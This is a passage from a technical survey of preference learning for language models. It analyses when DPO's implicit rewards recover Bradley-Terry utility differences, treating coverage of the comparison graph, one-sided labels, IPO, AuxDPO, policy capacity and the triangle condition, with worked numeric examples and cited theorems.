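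### Why uncompared responses can gain probability

A response that appears in no comparison forms a separate part of the comparison graph. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two compared responses a probability of 0.1, the worse one 0.5, and a third, which nobody compared, 0.4. The true utility difference between the compared responses is 1, and β is 0.5. Gradient descent on the tabular policy then ends at probabilities of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. The third response gains probability because the worse one loses more than the better one gains. The third response's implicit reward is 0.08, halfway between the other two (0.58 and −0.42), and would be the same whatever its true utility.

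*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports such a gain in a simulation. The simulation gave 500 responses random rewards between −10 and 10, drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 250 only, and trained with DPO. The average probability of the other 250 rose. It can also fall. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, plain gradient descent on a tabular policy lowers the total probability of the uncompared responses. The DPO loss does not depend on that total.

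They also prove how bad this can get, using an example with three responses, of which the reference policy can produce only two. If the implicit rewards of those two fall short of their correct values by the same small amount, the difference between them is still exact, but both probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−shortfall/β). The remaining probability goes to the third response, which gets 63% when β = 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

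The problem remains even though language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, its implicit reward would be about 13.8. This would have almost no effect on an average error weighted by the reference policy.

A condition called global coverage rules the example out. It requires that no policy give any response more than C times its reference probability. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition for a guarantee on the objective, and that with it the loss from imperfect learning is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square reward error. This bound is weak for long texts, since a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ allows C to be as large as 10⁶⁰. RLHF with a bounded reward model needs coverage only for policies near the reference, because it samples from the policy during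 training and penalizes drift from the reference wherever it occurs.

Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds that penalty to DPO using fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarization task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44% to 50%. The penalty makes the policy safer, but it also moves the optimum towards the reference policy, so the utility differences a developer reads off the model are biased.

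A policy that shares parameters across responses can make up for some missing comparisons. Song and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, and DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response even though it was in none of the comparisons. This result depends on having the right features, which is part of choosing the policy class.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, later proved a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of pairs sampled from the initial policy. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than C/n, where n is the number of comparisons and C here measures coverage of the features rather than of single responses. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the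 initial policy and the target.

Their remedy is to draw new pairs from the policy as it improves. Each batch then covers the target better than the last, and the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The theorem assumes linear features, exact Bradley-Terry labels and large enough batches. The method keeps the original reference policy in the loss throughout, so the final implicit reward still has the usual meaning.

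### Margin and connectivity

Many comparison graphs are neither split nor complete, but only weakly connected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures how strongly a graph is connected with the connectivity degree, λ. This is the smallest value that a certain ratio can take for any two scoring functions. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between the functions' predicted differences on the pairs that annotators compare. The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two functions over the responses one cares about. If two functions agree on every compared pair and disagree elsewhere, λ is zero and they cannot be distinguished from the data.

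For a table of m responses that matter equally, λ is m times the graph's Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard a graph is to cut in two. The four responses from before give:

| Comparisons | λ |
|---|---|
| All six pairs, equally often | 2.67 |
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, equally often | 0.78 |
| The same chain, with 2–3 only 1% of the time | 0.04 |
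| 1–2 and 3–4 only | 0 |

Their main bound concerns exactly the quantity at issue here, the squared error in the learned differences, averaged over test pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\, c_B}\left(\text{complexity} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The complexity term measures how easily the class of scoring functions fits random noise, and M_B is the largest possible loss. The bound holds if the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the true score belongs to the class, all scores lie between −B and B, and training finds the best fit to the sample. The bound is about 20 times larger for the chain with a rare middle link than for the even chain.

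The other factor in their account is margin, the size of the true difference between two responses. Wide margins make ranking easier, because an error smaller than the margin cannot reverse the order of a pair. But they make the size of the difference harder to estimate. The guarantee for sizes depends on c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), where B limits how large the scores can be. Raising B from 1 to 5 reduces c_B from 0.105 to 0.000045, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of more than 2,000.

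In simulations with 16 responses, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they sampled the losing response. Ranking accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. The scores ranged from −1 to 1, and increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced their error only from 0.24 to 0.10.

They then trained simple reward models on four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, which had the narrowest margins but the highest connectivity to the test data, gave 78.4% accuracy. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had wider margins but much lower connectivity, and training on them gave 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback's own training data, which had the widest margins and the second-highest connectivity, gave 82.2%. Four datasets are a small sample, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having a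 quarter of its connectivity. Accuracy also measures only whether a model ranks two responses in the right order, not whether it gets the size of the difference right.

Connectivity also affects training. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* bounds how fast gradient descent on the DPO loss converges, in terms of the same eigenvalue and the largest number of edges at any one response. If the policy can represent the true differences, the learned differences converge to them.

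### When the better response always wins

Even if annotators compare every pair, DPO can't fit a finite implicit reward difference d when the better response wins every time. The loss on a pair keeps falling as d grows, from 0.127 at d = 2 to 0.000045 at d = 10, so no finite value of d minimizes it.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, were the first to explain clearly what one-sided labels do to DPO. The optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero at any β, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near its reference has no effect. Even if people prefer a response only 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it about half the time.

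They showed this with three responses and one label per pair, with labels that ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. A separate reward model has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize reward models and in practice underfit them.

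Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

where ρ is again the log of the trained probability over the reference probability. Multiplying the target by β shows that IPO pulls the implicit reward difference of every labelled pair towards one half. Overshooting now costs as much as falling short, so the policy stays finite and β regains its grip.

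But IPO's implicit reward difference is no longer a utility difference. If annotators compare only two responses and one wins a share p of the time, setting the derivative of the squared loss to zero gives an implicit reward difference of p − 1/2. Utility differences of 1, 2 and 5 become 0.23, 0.38 and 0.49. With only two responses, one can recover the utility difference by adding one half and taking the log-odds. With more responses, IPO's optimum is the difference between the two responses' average win rates against the responses in the data, so the value for a pair depends on which other responses are included. IPO also doesn't solve the problem of disconnected comparison graphs. Azar and colleagues give an example with one uncompared response in which infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

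Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extended the analysis to more realistic datasets, where each response occurs in one pair and each pair has one label. For a table policy and any positive β, the implicit reward difference of every pair diverges at every global minimum. The minimum requires only that the losers' probabilities go to zero while the winners keep any nonzero probability, so nearly all the probability can move to responses outside the dataset. One-sided labels make the coverage problem worse because they remove all probability from the losers without determining where it goes.

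Fisch and colleagues propose training the implicit reward differences to match those of an explicit reward model, again with a squared loss. The targets are finite, and at the minimum the implicit reward differences match the reward model's. They equal the utility differences only if the reward model's differences do, and the reward model was trained on the same labels.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, are more worried about near-ties, which they say Bradley-Terry cannot capture perfectly. That seems mistaken, since Bradley-Terry represents an even split as a utility difference of zero. I find it more troubling that, by their count, the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If such a pair enters training with one response recorded as the winner, the loss pushes the implicit reward difference towards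 infinity when it should be zero.

Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a utility difference affects the labels only through how often the worse response wins. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a finite optimal reward exists if there are finitely many prompts and responses and every true choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring response removes the information about size, because it produces the same labels for a difference of 0.01 as for a difference of 5.

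Milder cleaning also distorts the size of utility differences. Suppose a dataset keeps only the majority vote of five independent annotators. A response that is better by 1 wins 73% of single votes but 88% of majority votes, so DPO would recover a difference of 1.95. A true difference of 2 would become 4.25. Majority labels pick the better response more often, which a developer might reasonably want, but training on them makes DPO overestimate how much better that response is.

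### What ten comparisons can show

With finite data, labels can be one-sided by luck. Suppose the true difference is 2, so that the better response wins 88% of the time, and ten annotators compare the pair. The fitted difference is the log-odds of the observed wins:

| Wins out of 10 | Probability | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | Infinite |
| 9 | 38% | 2.20 |
| 8 | 23% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 8% | 0.85 |
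| 6 or fewer | 2% | 0.41 or less |

The most likely outcome is close to the truth, but the fit diverges more than a quarter of the time. Large differences take far more data to estimate. A standard error of about 0.1 requires roughly 400 comparisons when the pair is evenly matched, 950 when the difference is 2, and 15,000 when it is 5. At a difference of 5, even 100 comparisons will all favor the same response about half the time.

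The estimate for a whole set of responses is finite exactly when, however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. Ford proved this in 1957, and Bong and Rinaldo restate it. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the response it beat. One must be able to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Undirected edges, which show only that two responses were compared, are not enough.

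Bong and Rinaldo also show when the condition is likely to hold. They weight each edge by σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is now the true difference, so a pair with a large difference gets a small weight even if annotators compare it often. They prove that with m responses and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√m if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted graph is at least 2 log(m)/n.

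A prompt with one pair and one label can never satisfy Ford's condition, so for a tabular policy, most preference datasets would yield no finite estimate for any prompt. Real policies can pool similar pairs if training does not memorize each label separately. If it does memorize them, the size of any finite implicit reward difference is determined by something other than the labels.

### Early stopping and regularization

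The length of training is one such factor. For a tabular policy trained on one-sided labels with small gradient steps, the implicit reward difference d after time t satisfies e^d + d − 1 = kt, where k is proportional to the learning rate and to β². Reaching a difference of 2 takes about three times as long as reaching 1, and each further unit multiplies the time by nearly three. The difference grows with the logarithm of training time, and β changes only the speed, as Fisch and colleagues also observe. If developers stop training at d = 2, that value reflects how long they trained.

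Stopping early also shrinks differences that have a finite target. When a one-sided pair reaches 2, a pair with plentiful labels and a true difference of 5 has reached 1.97, and one with a true difference of 2 has reached 1.45. The two differences are still in the right order, but their ratio has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.4.

Regularization replaces the infinite estimate with a finite one that depends on the penalty. A simple version adds half a win to each side before taking the log-odds. Ten wins out of ten then give 3.04 and nine out of ten give 1.85, both sensible guesses. But if each pair is labeled only once, every pair gets an estimate of 1.10 in favor of the winner, whatever the true utilities. The penalty hardly matters when each pair has many labels, but it determines the size of the estimate when each has only one. Capping the scores also guarantees a finite estimate, but Bong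 and Rinaldo object that users seldom know the right cap.

### How much data a guarantee requires

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state a current bound for DPO itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's score on the RLHF objective falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,R^2\,e^{4R}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

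N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C is a coverage coefficient that compares each policy in the class with the policy that produced the data. The conditions are Bradley-Terry labels, true rewards between 0 and R, pairs drawn independently from a fixed policy, and a class that contains the optimal policy for every reward in that range.

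Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the data the bound requires by about 220. The arithmetic for a single pair suggests that some exponential growth is real, because if the worse response almost never wins, it takes many comparisons to see it win. But the requirement for a single pair grows roughly like e^R, so the bound's e^(4R) is probably pessimistic for most pairs. The bound also covers the policy's overall score, so it does not guarantee that any particular difference is accurate.

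Viano and colleagues avoid the exponential by adding ratings of how much better the chosen response is. One of their two main algorithms, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss the squared error between the implicit reward difference and the rating. If the ratings are accurate and on the Bradley-Terry scale, both terms have the same target and the implicit reward still measures utility. The other algorithm, RDPO, builds the rating into the reward that the policy maximizes. By their formula for the optimal policy, the implicit reward equals the utility plus a multiple of the rating, so even perfect ratings would inflate every implicit reward difference.

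## Policies that cannot express the utility

A tabular policy can reproduce any set of utility differences, but a language model has a fixed number of weights, and changing one weight changes the probabilities of many responses at once. For some utilities, no setting of the weights makes the implicit reward differences equal the utility differences. Such a utility is not realizable, and the proof of equality fails for it even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the number of labels is unlimited, and training reaches the global minimum.

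### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO ends up in that case. Because the excess loss on each pair is a KL divergence, DPO chooses the weights θ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(d_{ij}(\theta))\big),$$

where n_ij is the number of times annotators compared responses i and j, p_ij is the true probability that i wins, and d_ij is the implicit reward difference. Among all the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, DPO picks the one closest to the utility, and pairs that annotators compared often count for more. If the utility is realizable, every term can be zero and the frequencies don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to trade an error on one pair against an error on another, and the frequencies set the terms of the trade.

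The derivative of the loss makes this concrete. At the minimum, for every weight θ_k,

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\big(\sigma(d_{ij}) - p_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial d_{ij}}{\partial \theta_k} = 0.$$

A tabular policy can bring every bracket to zero separately, but in a smaller class the errors only have to cancel in the sum. A difference that is too large on one pair can then offset a difference that is too small on another. Lopsided pairs have little influence on this balance because errors on them add so little to the loss. For small errors, a pair with a true difference of 5 counts about 1/38 as much as an evenly matched pair with the same number of comparisons.

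### A policy with one parameter

The counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues has one prompt and three responses with utilities 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and the trainable policy has a single adjustable number t:

$$\pi_t = \frac{(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1)}{e^{t}+e^{-t}+1}.$$

The implicit reward of response 1 is βt higher than that of response 3, and the implicit reward of response 2 is βt lower. The implicit reward of response 3 is therefore always halfway between the other two, although its true utility is lower than both of theirs.

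Suppose that annotators compare only responses 1 and 3, and that β = 2. The true difference is 1, so the loss is lowest at βt = 1, which gives t = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best response loses almost half its probability, and expected utility falls from 1 to 0.88. The implicit reward difference is exactly right for the pair that annotators compared. But the implicit reward of response 1 is 2 higher than that of response 2, when response 2 is actually better by 1.

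Comparing only responses 1 and 2 reverses the outcome. The true difference is −1 and the implicit difference is 2βt, so t = −0.25. Response 2 gains probability, and expected utility rises to 1.09. The table below adds other mixes of comparisons, all with β = 2. Its last column subtracts the KL penalty from expected utility, as the RLHF objective does.

| Comparisons | t | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected utility | After KL penalty |
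|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–3 only | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1–3 ten times as often as each other pair | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1–2 only | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 2–3 only | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
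| Best t for the RLHF objective | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

In the row below the 1–3 row, annotators compare every pair, with no limit on the number of labels, and the one-parameter policy still moves the wrong way. A tabular policy would recover all three differences from the same data, so the lack of comparisons with response 2 can't fully explain the failure in the 1–3 row. If the two other pairs are equally common, the sign of t flips once 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues point out that global coverage isn't enough either. With a uniform reference policy, global coverage holds because no policy can give any response more than three times its reference probability, but DPO still fails.

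RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail in this way. The reference policy belongs to the class and has zero KL penalty, so the best policy in the class scores at least as well as the reference on the objective, and its expected utility must be at least as high. But the comparison with DPO is fair only when the data determine the utility. A separate reward model trained only on comparisons between responses 1 and 3 couldn't estimate the utility of response 2 either.

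Changing β does not affect the implicit reward here, because the labels determine only the product βt, but it greatly changes the policy. At β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the 1–3 comparisons give t = 10, and the probability of the best response drops to about two in a billion.

### The large-β approximation

Real policy classes are curved, so Gopalan and colleagues study them close to the reference policy. If θ₀ denotes the reference policy's weights, a small change in the weights gives

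$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

With a larger β, the weights have to change less to produce a given implicit reward, so for fixed utilities the change in the weights shrinks like 1/β. The error of the approximation is at most on the order of β times the square of that change, so it also shrinks like 1/β. Within the approximation, the expressible rewards form a flat space with at most as many dimensions as the policy has weights. In the example, they are the multiples of (1, −1, 0), plus any constant. The projection result holds at any β, but the approximation is guaranteed only when β is large enough, and 0.1 may well be too small.

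The same approximation turns the RLHF objective into a simple quadratic problem. Expected utility changes linearly with the weights and the KL penalty quadratically, and the optimum is

$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}A\,u.$$

The vector u lists the utilities. Each column of the matrix A corresponds to one response and contains the gradient of that response's log-probability, multiplied by its reference probability and the probability of the prompt. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the KL divergence grows as the weights change, and F† is its pseudo-inverse.

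This formula depends on the utilities only through Au, so adding any vector δ in the null space of A (Aδ = 0) leaves the RLHF policy unchanged. For a tabular policy, the null space contains only vectors that are constant across the responses to each prompt. For a smaller policy class, it also contains other vectors, so utilities that differ in their differences between responses to the same prompt can lead to the same best policy.

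### AuxDPO

The method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, uses this freedom. It adds an auxiliary number δ(x, y) for each response inside the DPO loss, so that the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and it requires δ to stay in the null space. The weights and the auxiliary numbers together can express any utility, so nothing is unrealizable any longer. In the example, the null space consists of vectors of the form (a, a, b), and the utilities split as

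$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The policy can express (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and δ accounts for the rest. Training therefore ends at βt = −0.5 regardless of how often annotators compare each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. This is also the RLHF optimum under the approximation. At β = 2, t = −0.25 only roughly matches the exact optimum of −0.33. At β = 20, t = −0.025 and the exact optimum is −0.026.

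AuxDPO can recover the RLHF policy, but its implicit reward still isn't the utility. The implicit reward gives the correct difference between responses 1 and 2, but it puts response 2 above response 3 by 0.5 instead of 2 and wrongly puts response 3 above response 1. The missing information is in δ, which AuxDPO learns only for the responses in the training data, so δ isn't available for computing the utility of a new response.

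AuxDPO also does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. If annotators compare only responses 1 and 3, the loss requires βt + a − b = 1, which some a and b satisfy for every value of t. The loss therefore does not determine t, whereas DPO would choose a wrong value. The theorem's proof assumes that the labels determine all the utility differences.

The null-space condition is a further problem for large models. With n training pairs, AuxDPO has 2n auxiliary numbers, and the condition imposes one equation for each trainable weight. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than the number of weights. An exact constraint would then normally leave only δ = 0, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models they enforce the condition loosely, with a penalty computed on each batch. This allows a nonzero δ, but the theorem no longer covers the method. AuxDPO did beat DPO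 on held-out preferences, possibly because it corrects for limited capacity. Another possible reason is that the auxiliary numbers absorb part of each label and so limit the push towards extreme differences, which would help a policy of any size.

### When the reward model is the weaker part

A separate reward model also has limits. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, and scores both on the true utility minus the KL penalty.

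| | Reward class contains the utility | Reward class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class is too small | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When both classes are too small but express exactly the same differences, the two methods give identical policies, because they minimize the same loss over the same set of rewards and every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. DPO's weakness in the lower-left cell therefore comes from a mismatch between the two classes. In practice, the reward model is often smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI used with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

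Their counterexample for the lower-left cell uses the same one-parameter policy as the example above (possibly with more features), but with utilities r, r and 0. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest at t = 0 by symmetry, for any r and β, so DPO stays at the uniform policy. RLHF can do better by moving probability away from response 3, but a short calculation shows that it does so only when β is below r/3. This failure therefore occurs at small β, whereas the one that Gopalan and colleagues found persists at large β.

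The example also separates two aims that are easy to run together. Take r = 1 and β = 0.1. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses, say response 1, and scores 0.89 on the objective against DPO's 0.67. Yet if one reads utility differences off the two policies, DPO does better:

| Pair | True difference | DPO policy | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
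| 1 minus 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The RLHF policy favors one of two equally good responses as if it were far better, because no policy in this class can avoid the bad response otherwise. When the utility is not realizable, the best policy in the class may not be the one that best measures utility.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a policy can run out of capacity before a reward model of the same size because language models write one token at a time. A reward model scores the finished response, but a policy has to spread the same information over tokens. To choose an early token correctly, it must account for how the reference policy would continue. Suppose that a response has two tokens, that its utility is 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise, and that β = 0.5. The reference policy writes a good second token 90% of the time after opening with A, and 10% of the time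 after opening with B. The optimal policy's implicit reward for the first token must then be 0.71 higher for A than for B, whereas a reward model can ignore the first token because the utility depends only on the second.

With finite data, this extra complexity also increases the number of comparisons needed. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the utility depends on only k of d features of the first token, while the policy's target depends on many more. Reward learning that searches for the k relevant features has a squared error of order k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's is of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. This advantage is less secure than the rates suggest, because the search requires a lot of computation. For the estimator that requires less, their guarantee is only of order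 √(k log d / n), which is larger than DPO's d/n once n exceeds roughly d²/(k log d), and their lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d².

### Dimension and approximation error

The earlier *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for a reward that is a weighted sum of features and a policy whose log-probabilities are, up to a constant, also a weighted sum of features. It gives a sufficient condition for realizability: the reference policy belongs to the class, and every reward feature is a combination of policy features. The policy class also caps the size of the weights, and the cap has to be loose enough because the required weights grow like 1/β. The one-parameter example violates the condition on features, since its single feature takes the values 1, −1 and 0, and no multiple of that feature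 plus a constant gives 1, 2 and 0.

If the condition holds, the statistical part of RLHF's shortfall in expected utility is of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. With equal dimensions and β = 0.1, the two are equal at about 100 comparisons per feature. Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF is better when data are scarce and DPO when they are plentiful. Shi and colleagues object that with shared features both methods estimate the same parameters from the same data, so their sample complexity can't differ. They seem to be right, in which case the different rates come from the proofs. Dimension still matters, because a separate reward model has less to learn if the reward needs far fewer features than the policy.

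Nika and colleagues also let the true utility differ by up to ε from the best reward in the linear class. RLHF then has an extra shortfall of up to 2ε that more data cannot remove, while lowering β can reduce DPO's extra shortfall. They assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so this result belongs in the upper-right cell of the table from Shi and colleagues. Without that assumption, lowering β may not help. In the example with utilities r, r and 0, DPO's expected utility stays r/3 below the best possible at every β. For policies of this form with a fixed set of features, changing β also rescales the weights without changing which reward differences the class can express, so it does not help someone who wants to measure utility.

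### Do large networks make the problem small?

Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that DPO-trained policies can't express the true utility, because a reward function must score every possible response to every possible prompt, and a model with 7 or 13 billion weights can't vary in that many ways. It's true that such a model can't express almost any of the conceivable reward functions. But the utilities behind people's choices depend on things like accuracy and tone, which language models represent at least in part, so they aren't a random sample of those functions. The size of the error depends on how far the utility is from the reward functions the policy can express, which can't be determined by counting dimensions. By the same count, the reward model in RLHF couldn't express most reward functions either, since it is also a neural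 network.

Limited capacity should cause little error on the training data. If the gradients of the log-probabilities of the training responses are linearly independent, which is plausible when weights greatly outnumber responses, a small change in the weights can produce any desired set of differences on those responses. A large network would then fit the training pairs whatever the utility was, and any limit on its capacity would show up in the differences it assigns to new responses. A shortage of data also causes errors on new responses, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

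In most existing experiments, researchers restricted the model on purpose. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a network's layers, with 20 runs of each. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of layers trained, but gained little beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. Shi and colleagues froze the first half of the layers in a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, and RLHF then outperformed a version of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs. When they weakened the reward model instead, DPO did better. These results fit the theory, and they should worry developers who train only small adapters. They don't show that a fully trainable large model lacks capacity, and the small gain beyond 75% is mild evidence that it doesn't. The experiments also measured accuracy or policy quality, not the error in utility differences.

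A more direct test would generate Bradley-Terry labels from a known utility and track the loss on new pairs as the dataset grows. If the utility is realizable and training succeeds, the loss should approach the level set by choice randomness. If it levels off higher, and the gap narrows as the model gets bigger, capacity is the likely cause. In the three-response example with equal frequencies, choice randomness alone would allow a loss of 0.510, but the one-parameter policy can't get below 0.651. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits such a gap, DPO's excess loss, into a part that depends only on how the network represents responses and a remainder that also depends on the reward fitted on top. A large first part would suggest a limit that further training of the final layer could not remove.

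The projection theorem suggests another test that doesn't require a known utility. One can train two policies on plentiful comparisons of the same responses, but change how often each pair appears. If the utility is realizable, both policies should learn the same implicit reward differences. If those differences vary more between the two mixes than between repeated runs on the same mix, some assumption has failed. Limited capacity is one possible cause, and its effect should shrink as the model grows. If the discrepancy persists in much larger models, the choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

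## Preferences that no Bradley-Terry utility describes

A policy's implicit reward gives each response a single number. If people's choices don't reduce to one number per response, DPO can't reproduce them with any amount of capacity or data. A milder problem arises when a utility does drive the choices but the link function isn't the sigmoid. DPO then gets the sizes of the utility differences wrong. To separate these two problems from those in the earlier sections, we assume unlimited labels and a tabular policy.

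### The triangle condition

Write f(y₁, y₂) for the log-odds with which people choose y₁ over y₂ as answers to a given prompt. Under Bradley-Terry this is U(y₁) − U(y₂), so for any three responses

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0,$$

because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is Good's rule that odds multiply along a chain, written in logarithms.

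Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse, that a Bradley-Terry utility exists if the sum is zero for every three responses. The utility can be defined as U(y) = f(y, y₀) for any fixed response y₀. The condition for y, y′ and y₀ rearranges to f(y, y′) = f(y, y₀) − f(y′, y₀), which is U(y) − U(y′). The only other requirement is that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the log-odds, which fails if annotators favour whichever response they see first.

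The table gives four sets of choices among three responses A, B and C.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Log-odds summed around the triangle | Does a utility explain the choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0 | Yes, with the sigmoid |
| 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | −0.42 | Yes, with the cumulative normal |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | Not with any strictly increasing link |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | No |

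In the second row, the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, but the choice probabilities come from the cumulative normal distribution. A nonzero sum therefore shows that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not whether a utility exists.

The third row has a consistent order, but no strictly increasing link fits it. The utility gap between A and C would have to be the sum of two positive gaps, so people would have to choose A over C more than 70% of the time. A flat link would fit, because an annotator who picks the better response 70% of the time, however much better it is, produces exactly these choices, but the choices then carry no information about the size of the gaps. Pooling people with different utilities is one way such patterns arise.

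The last row is a cycle, in which each response beats one of the others and loses to the third. Mohri and Zhong point out that methods based on pairwise classification and randomized sorting can handle cycles, but those methods don't score responses, so they have no implicit reward.

The condition can fail only with three or more responses, so a dataset with one pair per prompt can't be used to test it directly. The condition still matters when someone uses the implicit reward to judge a third response.

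### What DPO recovers from a consistent order

In the third row, every log-odds is 0.85. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A wins 0.7 of its comparisons with B and 0.7 of those with C, and by symmetry the gap g between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so

$$\sigma(g) + \sigma(2g) = 1.4,$$

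which gives g ≈ 0.58. The implicit reward differences are therefore 0.58, 0.58 and 1.15. DPO gets the order and each response's overall win rate right, but it predicts 64%, 64% and 76% for three choices that all come out at 70%.

The final loss is 0.619, only slightly above the 0.611 that a model free to predict each pair separately would reach. The loss alone therefore gives little reason to suspect that two of the differences are about a third smaller than the log-odds and the other is about a third larger.

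Those differences also depend on which comparisons the dataset contains:

| Comparisons | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| A–B and A–C only | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| A–C ten times as often as each other pair | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In the second row, DPO treats B and C as equally good, although people choose B over C 70% of the time. Any two of the three pairs connect all three responses, so if the preferences followed Bradley-Terry, every row would be the same.

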